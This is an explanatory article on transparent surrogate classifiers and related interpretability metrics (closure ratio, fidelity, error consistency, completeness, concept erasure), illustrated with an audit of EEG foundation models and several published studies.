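# Transparent surrogate classifiers: testing whether human-interpretable features account for a neural model's performance

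## What the test asks and what it compares

A neural network can perform a task well without anyone knowing which properties of its inputs account for the result. Experts in the field usually have a list of properties they understand and think relevant, such as the strength of particular brain rhythms in neurology, or sentence length and word frequency in linguistics. Researchers can fit a transparent surrogate classifier to find out how much of the network's performance those properties can account for. They measure the listed properties on every input, fit a simple classifier to those measurements alone, and compare its score with the network's. If the scores are similar, the listed properties suffice for that level of performance. A much lower score for the simple classifier means that the list is incomplete or that the classifier combines the properties too crudely.

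A classifier is any rule that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "depressed" or "healthy". The *full model* is the network under study together with the output layer that produces the class. Each layer of the network computes a vector of numbers for the input, called a *representation*, and these numbers generally have no names. A *feature* is a named, measurable property of the input, such as the length of a text in words. A *feature catalogue* is a list of features that people fixed before running the test.

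The surrogate is often a logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With more than two classes, it has a set of weights for each class. Anyone can inspect the weights, but the model becomes less transparent as their number grows. A model with six weights is easy to understand, while few people could hold one with 300 in mind. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) find no consensus on what makes a model interpretable, only general agreement that regressions, rule lists and decision trees qualify when they have few parameters.

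### Scores and the closure ratio

The comparison is meaningful only on data that neither model learned from, so researchers split their data into three sets. They fit the weights on a training set, use a validation set to choose settings such as how heavily to penalise large weights, and compute the final scores on a test set not used in either step.

For two classes, a common score is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *ASMIL* (2026), a paper on classifying images of tissue slides, interprets AUC as the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

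Macro-F1 suits tasks with several classes. For each class, precision is the share of the classifier's assignments to that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true members that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low when either is low. For example, precision of 0.9 and recall of 0.3 give an F1 of 0.45. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the classes, counting rare classes as much as common ones. Its maximum is 1, but the score for guessing depends on the classes. Uniform guessing scores about 0.5 with two equally common classes and about 0.2 with five.

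Because guessing already earns points, dividing the surrogate's score by the full model's would flatter the surrogate. The closure ratio first subtracts a *floor*, usually the score of a classifier that received uninformative features. The upper reference score, usually the full model's, is the *ceiling*:

$$\text{closure ratio} = \frac{\text{surrogate score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

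Suppose the floor is an AUC of 0.50, the surrogate reaches 0.80 and the full model reaches 0.90. The full model exceeds the floor by 0.40 and the surrogate exceeds it by 0.30, so the closure ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The remaining quarter of the full model's advantage is the *residual*. Dividing the surrogate's AUC by the full model's would give 0.89, but random guessing would score 0.56 on that scale. The completeness score, a measure from research on concept-based explanations, has the same form as the closure ratio.

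The ratio can fall below 0 or above 1. In the same example, a surrogate that scores 0.92 has a ratio of 1.05, and one that scores below the floor has a negative ratio.

### A worked case: brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The voltage at each electrode is a mixture of slow and fast oscillations, which a Fourier transform separates by frequency. The squared amplitude at a frequency is the *power* there, and the sum over a range of frequencies is *band power*. Researchers report band power either as an absolute amount or, as *Resting-state EEG changes associated with cognitive decline in Parkinson’s disease* describes, relative to the total over all bands.

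The bands are roughly associated with states of mind. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* links delta, the slowest, with deep sleep, theta with drowsiness, alpha with relaxed alertness and beta with focused alertness; the role of gamma, the fastest, is still disputed. A sleep specialist can therefore understand and check a statement such as "this half-minute has high relative delta power."

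Neural networks for EEG learn from the raw voltages instead of using this vocabulary. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) audits three of them, CSBrain, CBraMod and LaBraM. All three are foundation models, meaning networks pretrained on large unlabelled collections and then adapted to particular tasks. The auditors kept the pretrained networks frozen and used a linear output layer for each of five clinical tasks. Each data row in the table below is one stretch of recording.

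| Task | Dataset | Score | Training rows | Test rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Mumtaz | AUC | 4,891 | 1,211 |
| Stress | Mental Arithmetic | AUC | 1,343 | 192 |
| Sleep staging | ISRUC-Sleep | macro-F1 | 71,180 | 8,700 |
| Seizure type | TUSL | macro-F1 | 109 | 105 |
| Seizure detection | Siena | AUC | 29,671 | 14,252 |

The datasets vary widely in size, and TUSL is tiny. Each is split by person, so no one's recordings appear in both the training and test data, and a classifier cannot improve its test score by recognising individuals.

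The EEG audit's catalogue has 63 hand-crafted features in six families. Sixteen describe the spectrum, including the power in five bands between 0.5 and 45 Hz and ratios such as theta to beta. Fourteen describe relations between electrodes, such as how strongly their signals correlate. Eleven describe time and frequency together, such as how much the strength of a rhythm fluctuates within a recording. Ten measure the shape of the voltage trace, such as its variance or how often it crosses zero. Seven measure the trace's irregularity, and five measure the coupling between slow and fast rhythms. Clinicians and neuroscientists had already developed all of these features over decades. With three models and five tasks, there are 945 combinations of model, task and feature.

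### Encoded, used, recovered

Finding familiar features in a network's representation shows that they are present. Explaining the network's performance also requires knowing whether it depends on each feature and whether the features together are enough to perform as well as the network.

A feature counts as *encoded* when a probe, a simple model trained on the representation, can predict its value. The EEG audit fitted one probe at each layer using ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Of the 945 combinations, 847 (89.6%) met the audit's criteria.

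An encoded feature counts as *used* when erasing it lowers the full model's task score. Erasure removes the directions that linearly predict the feature from the representation, and the rest of the network then runs on the edited vector. In the audit, the score also had to fall by more than it did when random directions were erased. Of the 945 combinations, 648 met both conditions. Another 199, nearly a quarter of the encoded ones, showed no confirmed use. The network may still use some of these features, since a statistical test can miss a small effect.

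Many encoded features failed the test for use, which is consistent with other research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, gives two reasons to distrust a successful probe. The probe may detect a correlate of the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech, and later layers may never use the information. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested the second possibility by removing properties from a network's representations and measuring the change in behaviour. They concluded that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance to the task, according to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026). In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing internal components that mattered to both a probe and the model flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number that mattered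 only to the probe.

*Recovered* performance also differs from these measures because the surrogate doesn't use the network. It receives features computed from the raw input and learns its own weights. Suppose a network classifies hotel reviews as favourable or unfavourable. A probe might decode each review's length from the network's activations, even though erasing that information doesn't change the network's output. The network might use exclamation marks even though they predict little by themselves. A surrogate that counts words like "dirty" and "refund" might match the network's score even if the network relies mainly on sentence structure, because both kinds of evidence correlate with guests being unhappy.

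The EEG audit connects the questions by giving its surrogate only the features that passed the erasure test, and these recover 79.3% of the full models' advantage on average. This result is more informative about the networks than one from a surrogate built on an arbitrary list of features. It doesn't show whether a network combines the features similarly to a logistic regression, and the audit's appendix includes the warning that "closure-supported does not imply complete explanation".

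### Earlier surrogates and concept bottlenecks

Researchers were extracting simple models from neural networks by the 1990s. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a network into a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the features. TREPAN labels the training examples with the network's outputs instead of the true labels, then generates further inputs where more evidence is needed and labels them the same way. At each step it extends the tree at the branch where the most disagreement with the network remains, up to a limit that Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

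On a heart-disease dataset, the network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly, and the tree TREPAN extracted from it classified 81.8% correctly. C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns trees directly from the data, reached 71.0%, and a second conventional algorithm, which could use the same richer kind of test as TREPAN, reached 74.6%. The extracted tree gave the same answer as the network in 94.1% of cases, a measure known as *fidelity*. All four classifiers used the same 13 features, so the conventional trees did worse because of how they learned, not because of the features. A low score from a surrogate may likewise reflect how it was trained rather than the features it was given.

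Concept bottleneck models instead build the named properties into the network. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues studied a version in which one part of the network predicts a set of human-specified concepts from the input, and a second part predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A user can then correct a concept, for example by telling the model that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the x-ray, and see the prediction change. Models of this kind existed by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy.

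Koh and colleagues found that the bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all. When grading arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. When sorting bird photographs into 200 species, the standard network misclassified 17.5% of them. The bottleneck models for this task used 112 attributes, such as wing colour, with a logistic regression as the last step. They misclassified 24.0% when the last step was trained on the true attributes and 19.9% when both parts of the model were trained together.

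Joint training lets the network adjust its concepts to help with the task, so they may no longer mean what their labels suggest. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) examined which parts of the input drove the learned concepts and found nothing that corresponded to their meaning. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a related problem, leakage, in which the concept scores carry extra information about the answer and the last step relies on it. A surrogate on hand-crafted features largely avoids these problems because a written formula defines "alpha power" before training starts. However, its catalogue can contain only properties for which somebody has a formula. A radiologist can easily name a bone spur in an x-ray, for example, but it is hard to define one in terms of pixels.

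### Reasons to run the test

An auditor wants to know whether a network's performance depends on unfamiliar features. Craven and Shavlik argued that designers and users need to understand how a system reaches its decisions before they can be confident in it. A high closure ratio offers limited reassurance, because it shows only that known features can account for most of the score. A large residual is a reason to keep looking, since it could come from a real clinical sign or from an unwanted signal, such as a difference between two hospitals' recording equipment.

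Someone deploying a classifier may care less about the network itself than about whether to keep it. Vidal and Ferry cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's view that interpretable models should come first wherever possible in high-stakes settings. They add that many prediction problems have several quite different models with nearly equal accuracy, which makes a simple substitute worth looking for. For this decision, the raw difference in score matters more than the ratio. If the floor is an AUC of 0.50, the surrogate scores 0.51 and the full model scores 0.52, the ratio is only 0.5, but switching to the surrogate lowers AUC by just 0.01.

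Scientists, unlike the auditor, can see a residual as an opportunity, because the network may have picked up a regularity in the data that nobody has named. Tasks with low closure are reasonable places to look for one. In *New avenues for understanding what deep networks learn from EEG*, visualisations of networks that separate healthy from pathological recordings showed useful information at frequencies below the delta band, which earlier visualisations had not highlighted. This slow activity is one candidate, and the band-power features in the EEG audit's catalogue leave it out because they start at 0.5 Hz.

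## Deciding what the surrogate must reproduce

The usual target for fitting and scoring a surrogate is the true labels, such as the diagnosis for each recording. A good score then means that the features suffice for the task, regardless of what the full model does. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* takes this approach, since its closure ratio compares scores on the task.

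Another possible target is the full model's outputs, including its mistakes. A good score then means that the features predict the model's behaviour. Researchers can also learn a mapping from the features to the representation at some layer of the network, then let the later layers produce the answer. Success here means that the features carry enough information for those layers to use.

Someone who wants to replace a bank's loan-approval model needs to predict who will repay, whereas someone who suspects that the model favours certain professions needs to predict whom it approves. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) use this example in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* to argue that actual repayment is irrelevant to how a profession influenced the model.

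A surrogate can be trained on one target and scored against another. Craven and Shavlik, for example, trained TREPAN on a network's outputs but also scored it against the true diagnoses. Training on outputs is often cheaper, since true labels can be expensive to collect.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

A closure ratio computed from accuracy can be 1 even when the surrogate and the full model often disagree. Suppose each classifies 80% of cases correctly in a task with two classes. The ratio is then 1 however their errors overlap. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Two wrong answers must match when there are only two classes, so the classifiers agree on 68% of cases. If they never err on the same case, exactly one of them is wrong on 40% of cases and they agree on the other 60%. If they err on exactly the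 same cases, they always agree.

Fidelity constrains accuracy much more tightly. Two classifiers that agree on 95% of cases can't differ in accuracy by more than five percentage points. But high fidelity doesn't guarantee a high closure ratio. If the floor is 50% and the full model is 55% accurate, a surrogate that agrees with the model on 95% of cases could still be no more accurate than the floor.

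Raw agreement has its own problem, which is that accurate classifiers agree often by chance. Two independent classifiers with 90% accuracy agree on 82% of cases. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

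Here c_obs is the share of cases on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong, p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors are independent. The formula has the same form as the closure ratio, with chance agreement as the floor and perfect agreement as the ceiling. For the two classifiers with 80% accuracy, error consistency is 0 when their errors are independent, (0.60 − 0.68)/0.32 = −0.25 when they never err on the same case, and 1 when they always err on the same cases.

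TREPAN's heart-disease tree agreed with its network on 94.1% of cases. The reported figures are averages, but if we treat them as results from a single test set, the two classifiers' accuracies imply chance agreement of about 71.9%, so error consistency is about 0.79. The tree reproduced many of the network's individual mistakes as well as its overall accuracy.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret error consistency using a hypothetical second classifier that copies the first one's result on some cases and otherwise responds independently, with the same accuracy. Error consistency then equals the share of copied responses. For two classifiers with 80% accuracy, a value of 0.5 corresponds to copying half the time and agreeing on 84% of cases.

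This interpretation fails when the two models' accuracies differ, because the difference limits how high the score can be. If the full model is 90% accurate and the surrogate 80%, they can agree on at most 90% of cases, and error consistency can't exceed 0.62. If the full model makes no errors and the surrogate makes some, the score is 0 however good the surrogate is. Error consistency is therefore a poor measure for tasks on which the full model makes almost no errors.

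It is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval still spanned about 0.2 with 400 test cases. Two of the five EEG tasks have fewer than 400 test rows, and rows from the same person are not independent. Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means drawing cases at random with replacement, recomputing the score many times and reporting the range of the middle 95% of the results.

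With more than two classes, two classifiers can both be wrong and still give different answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) points out that error consistency counts this as agreement, so two models that are always wrong in different ways get a perfect score. Error consistency also ignores confidence. A model that gives two classes probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 is nearly identical to one that gives 0.51 and 0.49, but their top answers differ.

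Goel and colleagues propose a replacement called CAPA. For each case, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products, which gives the chance that answers drawn from the two models would match. It then averages these chances across cases and corrects for the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies. With two classes and only top answers available, CAPA reduces to error consistency.

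CAPA's correction assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options, but models choose some wrong options more often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that two different models' wrong answers coincided up to 3.2 times as often as an even spread implies. It instead uses the measured rate at which other pairs of models share wrong answers as the baseline. In sleep staging, where neighbouring stages are easy to confuse, a surrogate could share many of the full model's errors merely because the same cases are ambiguous for both.

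Geirhos and colleagues developed error consistency to compare people with image-recognition networks. Networks with different architectures made strongly overlapping errors, but their overlap with people was close to chance on line drawings and on images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a similar strategy. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that always produce the same output by different steps. Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity would therefore not establish how the full model arrives at its answers.

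### Mapping the features back into the network

The completeness score uses part of the network in the test. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) splits a trained network f into two parts. The earlier layers φ turn an input x into a representation, which the later layers h turn into a probability for each class. A concept is a direction in the representation space. An input's concept score measures how strongly its representation points in that direction, with values below a threshold set to zero.

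With v(x) standing for the list of concept scores, a mapping g turns that list back into a full representation, which the original later layers then process as usual. The completeness score is

$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g \, P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v(x)))\big] - a_r}{P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\big] - a_r}$$

The first term in the numerator is the best accuracy that any mapping g can achieve in predicting the true labels y from the concept scores alone. The first term in the denominator is the full model's accuracy. The baseline, a_r, is the accuracy of random guessing. In practice, Yeh and colleagues used a small neural network with 500 hidden units as the mapping.

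A network classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Four automatically discovered concepts, two mostly negative and two mostly positive, had a completeness score of 0.97 for this network. If random guessing is right half the time, this corresponds to an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 88.8% from the four concepts alone.

Yeh and colleagues also give an example in which leaving out one relevant concept reduces completeness from 1 to 0. Each input is a list of m independent coin flips, and the model outputs their XOR, which is 1 when the number of heads is odd and 0 when it is even. Completeness is 1 when all m flips are known, because they determine the output. If any one flip is unknown, a prediction can do no better than a guess, because that flip decides whether the count is odd or even. Completeness is then 0, although the output depends on every known flip.

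A low score therefore doesn't show that the features in hand are irrelevant. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, advise users with a low score to label further concepts that might matter. In the same example, a logistic regression that received all m flips (with m at least 2) would still perform at chance, since no single flip makes either output more likely. The flexible mapping g can combine the flips, so a low completeness score indicates missing features rather than a classifier too simple to combine them. A low closure ratio from a logistic regression could have either cause, so it needs a separate test for such interactions.

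Yeh and colleagues kept the network's later layers so that the score would depend on the model's own architecture and parameters, and because training only g takes less computation than training a whole classifier. Keeping these layers only partly constrains the result. Because g was trained on the true labels, it can compute the answer differently from the original network and produce any representation that the later layers will convert into that answer. High completeness shows that the concepts contain enough information to get the right answers out of those layers, but the original network may still combine the concepts differently.

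Feng and colleagues replaced the true labels with the model's own predictions. The full model then matches the labels on every case, so the denominator becomes 1 − a_r and the score becomes a chance-corrected measure of fidelity. For a single yes-or-no concept and a two-class model, they showed that training a mapping is unnecessary. When the concept is present, the best guess is the answer the model gives more often in such cases, and the same rule applies when the concept is absent.

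Suppose that 40% of hotel reviews mention dirt, and that a network classifies 90% of those reviews as unfavourable and 80% of the others as favourable. Knowing only whether a review mentions dirt, one can predict the network's output with an accuracy of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 84%. If random guessing is 50% accurate, completeness is (0.84 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.68. Feng and colleagues interpret completeness as a measure of sufficiency. Necessity depends instead on how many of the reviews classified as unfavourable mention dirt. The network classifies 48% of all reviews as unfavourable, 36% that mention dirt and 12% that don't, so the concept is present in three quarters of its unfavourable classifications.

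### When good reconstruction guarantees completeness

A stricter approach is to make the mapping reproduce the network's actual representation instead of merely the right answer. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, proved that success at this limits how incomplete the features can be:

$$\text{incompleteness} \le \text{fidelity error} \le L \times \text{reconstruction error}$$

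Reconstruction error is the root-mean-square distance between the network's original representations and those rebuilt from the concepts. Fidelity error is the same kind of distance between the network's original outputs and the outputs its later layers produce from the rebuilt representations. Incompleteness is the smallest output error that any function of the concepts could achieve. L, the Lipschitz constant of the later layers, limits how much they can magnify a difference between two representations.

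The proof has two steps. First, the later layers can turn an error in the rebuilt representation into an output error at most L times as large. Second, rebuilding the representation and running the later layers is one way to predict the outputs from the concepts, so the best predictor's error is no larger. With a reconstruction error of 0.2 and L = 3, for instance, the fidelity error is at most 0.6.

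Neither step depends on where the concepts come from, so the argument also covers hand-crafted features computed from the raw input, provided the mapping goes from those features to the network's representation.

Kůr and colleagues compared the limit with the actual error in ResNet-50, an image classifier, using five concept-extraction methods. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the limit just before the final layer and about a tenth of it one stage earlier. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions to which the later layers were insensitive. Retraining those layers on the concepts lowered the output error by at most about 9%, so the original layers were already close to the best the researchers could find.

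A small reconstruction error is thus good evidence that a catalogue is complete, but a large one is only weak evidence that it isn't. A foundation model's representation may contain a great deal that a particular task doesn't need, so a catalogue could reconstruct it badly and still contain everything relevant to the task.

Yeh and colleagues had earlier proved the narrower result that principal components, the directions in which representations vary most, maximise a version of the completeness score. The result holds only under conditions they describe as extremely stringent, and principal components rarely correspond to anything people can name.

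### Predicting a model's essay scores

Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, chose the full model's outputs as the surrogate's target. They studied neural networks that score student essays, using about 12,700 responses to each of three writing prompts from Grades 6 and 8. For each prompt, they trained one network to score Expression and another to score Conventions, which covers grammar, mechanics and usage. All six networks were versions of DeBERTa, a pretrained language model. Their agreement with human graders ranged from .78 to .89 on quadratic weighted kappa, a chance-corrected measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

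Each essay also had values for 61 features, including sentence length, vocabulary diversity, punctuation problems and the overlap in words between neighbouring sentences. Hemenway and Wolfe used these features to predict the networks' scores in four ways. Three were linear regressions on summaries of the features. The fourth used the 61 features directly in a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They measured fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the networks' scores that the surrogate reproduces. A surrogate that always predicts the average score has an R² of 0, so R² already compares each surrogate with a simple baseline.

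| Surrogate | R² across six networks | Essays for the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, averages of six groups chosen in advance | .33–.57 | Same as for fitting |
| Linear, averages of clusters of correlated features | .26–.55 | Same as for fitting |
| Linear, up to eight statistical factors | .43–.86 | Same as for fitting |
| Random forest, individual features | .81–.95 | Held out |

The random forest performed best on every network, even though it was the only surrogate tested on essays that were not used to fit it. The catalogue contained enough information to predict most of the networks' behaviour, but a reader who saw only the linear results would have badly underestimated how much it contained.

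The comparison does not show why the forest did better. It could capture curved relationships and interactions, but it also had all 61 features, while the regressions had only a few averages or factors. A linear regression on all 61 would have helped separate these explanations. The forest is also hard to call transparent, because it had 100 trees, each with up to ten successive splits and as many as 1,024 endpoints. Hemenway and Wolfe needed another method, SHAP, to estimate how much each feature contributed to the forest's predictions.

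In their fidelity test, the feature estimated to be most important for all six networks was "cohesion strength", a combination of word overlap between neighbouring sentences and the number of sentences. For Expression, features that one of the researchers had matched to the grading rubric accounted for 90% to 95% of the leading features' importance. For Conventions, such features accounted for only 12% to 18%, as cohesion and completeness outweighed grammar and punctuation.

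The Conventions networks may have rewarded long, connected essays instead of correct ones. Hemenway and Wolfe don't treat the result as proof that the networks were measuring the wrong thing, because the grammar features were crude and a single researcher matched the features to the rubric. Their R² values also don't measure how well the same 61 features would predict the human grades.

### Agreement on answers and on what drives them

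A surrogate may predict the full model's answers but respond to different parts of the input. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured this for pairs of language models, since researchers might study a surrogate language model in place of one whose internals are not public. The same problem can arise with a simple classifier.

They tested eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. One of their benchmarks was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question they recorded a model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities for the two answers. They deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed, which shows how much each sentence influenced the answer. For each pair of models they computed the squared correlation, r², between the two models' log-odds, and did the same for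 the changes.

The median r² was .718 for predictions and .451 for the effects of deleting sentences. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead, the median for deletion effects fell to .168. Noise explains little of the gap at the sentence level, since repeated measurements on the same models agreed with an r² of at least .913. Across all the benchmarks, agreement was higher for predictions than for deletion effects in 360 of 385 comparisons.

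Much of the high agreement on predictions came from the models' knowing the right answers, however. Two competent models both lean towards "yes" when the answer is yes and towards "no" when it is no, which produces a strong correlation even if their confidence varies independently within each group. The gap shrank or reversed when Chlenski and colleagues held the true answer fixed:

| BoolQ questions | Median r², predictions | Median r², sentence deletions |
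|---|---|---|
| All | .718 | .451 |
| Answer true | .498 | .428 |
| Answer false | .407 | .429 |
| Answer true, both models right | .214 | .559 |
| Answer false, both models right | .197 | .508 |

The last two rows need some caution because keeping only the questions that both models got right removes much of the variation in their log-odds, which tends to lower the correlation between their predictions. Even without those rows, the rows for a fixed true answer show that overall agreement can overstate how similar two models are.

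If a transparent surrogate and the full model are both accurate, their outputs will likewise correlate, even when the surrogate captures nothing particular to the model. Computing fidelity separately for each true class reduces this effect. Researchers can also repeat the deletion test by removing a sentence from a text, recomputing the text's features, and checking whether the surrogate's output changes as much as the full model's. Chlenski and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on both predictions and the effects of deletions whenever one model is used to explain another.

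### Choosing a target and reporting both scores

The researcher should choose the surrogate's target based on the claim they want to make. If the claim is that known features suffice for a task, or that a simple classifier could replace the full model, they should train and score the surrogate on the true labels. If it is about how the full model behaves, including its mistakes or biases, they should use the model's outputs instead. To claim that the features suffice for the model's later computation, they need to map the features back into the network, preferably with a mapping that has to reproduce the representation.

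Most audits make claims about both the task and the model, so they should report the closure ratio on the labels alongside a measure of fidelity. As a precedent from loan scoring, *Distill-and-Compare* (2017) fits one transparent model to a black-box system's risk scores and another to whether borrowers actually defaulted. Both use the same features, data and type of model. If each fits its target well, differences between the two models probably reflect differences between the risk scores and the real outcomes.

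Suppose the floor is 50%, the full model is 90% accurate, a surrogate trained on the labels is 86% accurate, and the two agree on 85% of cases. The closure ratio is 0.36/0.40 = 0.90, which alone would suggest a nearly complete explanation, but error consistency is only about 0.29, far below the maximum of 0.81 that their accuracies allow. The surrogate does the task almost as well as the full model but makes largely different mistakes.

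A second surrogate, trained on the full model's outputs with the same features, would help to interpret this result. If it agrees with the full model on 95% of new cases, the features can predict the model's behaviour, and the first surrogate had learned a different way to do the task. If agreement stays near 85%, either the model responds to something outside the catalogue or the surrogate is too simple to combine the features as needed.

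## Selecting features from a human-made catalogue

After choosing a target, researchers decide which features to give the surrogate. The simplest choice is the whole catalogue, but then the surrogate's score may come partly or wholly from features the network ignores. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* therefore screens its 63 features separately for each of the 15 model-task pairs and gives the surrogate only those that count as both encoded and used.

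### Finding the encoded features

Each of the EEG networks has twelve blocks of layers. For every stretch of recording, the auditors averaged each block's activations over electrodes and time, giving a vector h of 200 numbers per block. They computed each feature's value z from the raw voltages. Most features have a separate value at each electrode, so for these z holds six summary statistics across electrodes: the mean, standard deviation, median, lower and upper quartiles, and maximum.

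At each block, a ridge-regression probe predicts z from h. It uses the weights W and constants b that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert z_i - W h_i - b\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2$$

over the training rows, where λ sets the penalty on large weights. The auditors tried four values of λ between 0.1 and 100 and kept the one that worked best on the validation set. They scored the probe by R², counting negative values as zero and averaging over the columns of z.

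The block with the highest validation R² is the feature's peak layer. To count as encoded, a feature needs an R² of at least 0.04 there. This R² must also exceed that of two control probes by at least 0.01, one trained on the feature's values shuffled among recordings and the other on Gaussian random numbers, and exceed the R² at the second-best layer by 0.002. No single column of z may supply more than 90% of the total R² unless z has only one column.

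These thresholds are easy to meet. An R² of 0.04 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.2 between the predicted and actual values. No probe can predict shuffled or random values on new data, so the controls' R² should be close to zero, and a feature that reaches 0.04 will almost always clear the margin over them as well.

Researchers who probe language models have a harder control than shuffling features. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) describes the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, in which each word has a fixed but meaningless label. A probe can succeed by learning which label goes with each word. Probes often do well on these tasks, so high accuracy partly reflects what the probe itself can learn. Shuffling the EEG features destroys the consistency that a probe would need to learn in this way.

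Every feature passed the screen in at least one pairing. The low threshold made little difference to the spectral features, whose median R² was between 0.7 and 0.85 across the pairings. It mattered more for features that measure coupling between rhythms or relations between electrodes, which the probes read less accurately. The 98 combinations that failed may still be readable, since a feature with nearly the same R² at two neighbouring layers fails the peak-layer condition.

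### From reading to erasing

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 review of probing classifiers among several works that warn against inferring that a model uses a feature because a probe can detect it.

Elazar and colleagues showed that a probe can accurately detect a property that a model hardly uses. They removed grammatical properties from the final layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words, and measured how its accuracy changed. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Removing this property left BERT's word predictions about as accurate as before (94.2%, up from 94.0%). A probe could also identify coarse parts of speech, such as noun or verb, with 92% accuracy. Removing those cut word-prediction accuracy from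 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. They concluded that probe accuracy doesn't track importance, but they based this on only six properties, which is too few to estimate a correlation well.

The EEG audit applies the same idea with a simpler eraser. It starts from the cross-covariance of the representation and the feature,

$$\Sigma_{hz} = \mathbb{E}\big[(h-\mu_h)(z-\mu_z)^\top\big]$$

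where μ_h and μ_z are the training-set means. This is a matrix with 200 rows and one column for each column of z, and each entry measures how one coordinate of h varies with one column of z. A singular value decomposition, Σ_hz = USVᵀ, finds perpendicular directions in the representation space (the columns of U) and how strongly each covaries with the feature (the singular values in S). The auditors kept the directions whose singular values exceeded a very small threshold. Writing U_r for these directions, the erased representation is

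$$h' = h - U_r U_r^\top (h-\mu_h)$$

Every recording now has the average value along the chosen directions, and everything perpendicular to them stays the same. The remaining layers then run on h′ with their original weights. The drop in task score is Δ = M(f) − M(f′), where f is the full model, f′ is the model with the edit, and M is AUC or macro-F1.

### How the eraser differs from LEACE

The auditors call their method "LEACE-style", after a technique that Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LEACE*. LEACE makes the smallest change to the representation, on average, that prevents any linear model from predicting the feature. It first *whitens* the data, rescaling them so they vary equally in every direction. It then removes the directions that covary with the feature and reverses the rescaling, whereas the audit's eraser skips the whitening.

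The difference is easiest to see when z is a single number. Let c be the covariance of h with z, and let β be the weights of an ordinary linear regression that predicts z from h. The two erasers are then

$$h'_{\text{audit}} = h - \frac{c^\top(h-\mu_h)}{c^\top c}\,c, \qquad h'_{\text{LEACE}} = h - \frac{\beta^\top(h-\mu_h)}{\beta^\top c}\,c$$

The audit's eraser and LEACE both move the representation along c. The eraser removes everything that lies along c, whatever it represents, while LEACE moves the representation only in proportion to the regression's prediction of the feature.

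In a small example from Belrose and colleagues, a representation has two coordinates, x₁ and x₁ + z, where x₁ and z are each 1 or −1 at random. Only the second coordinate covaries with z, so an eraser like the audit's sets it to zero, which also removes the copy of x₁ there. LEACE replaces the second coordinate with x₁, which hides z from linear models and changes the representation half as much in mean squared distance.

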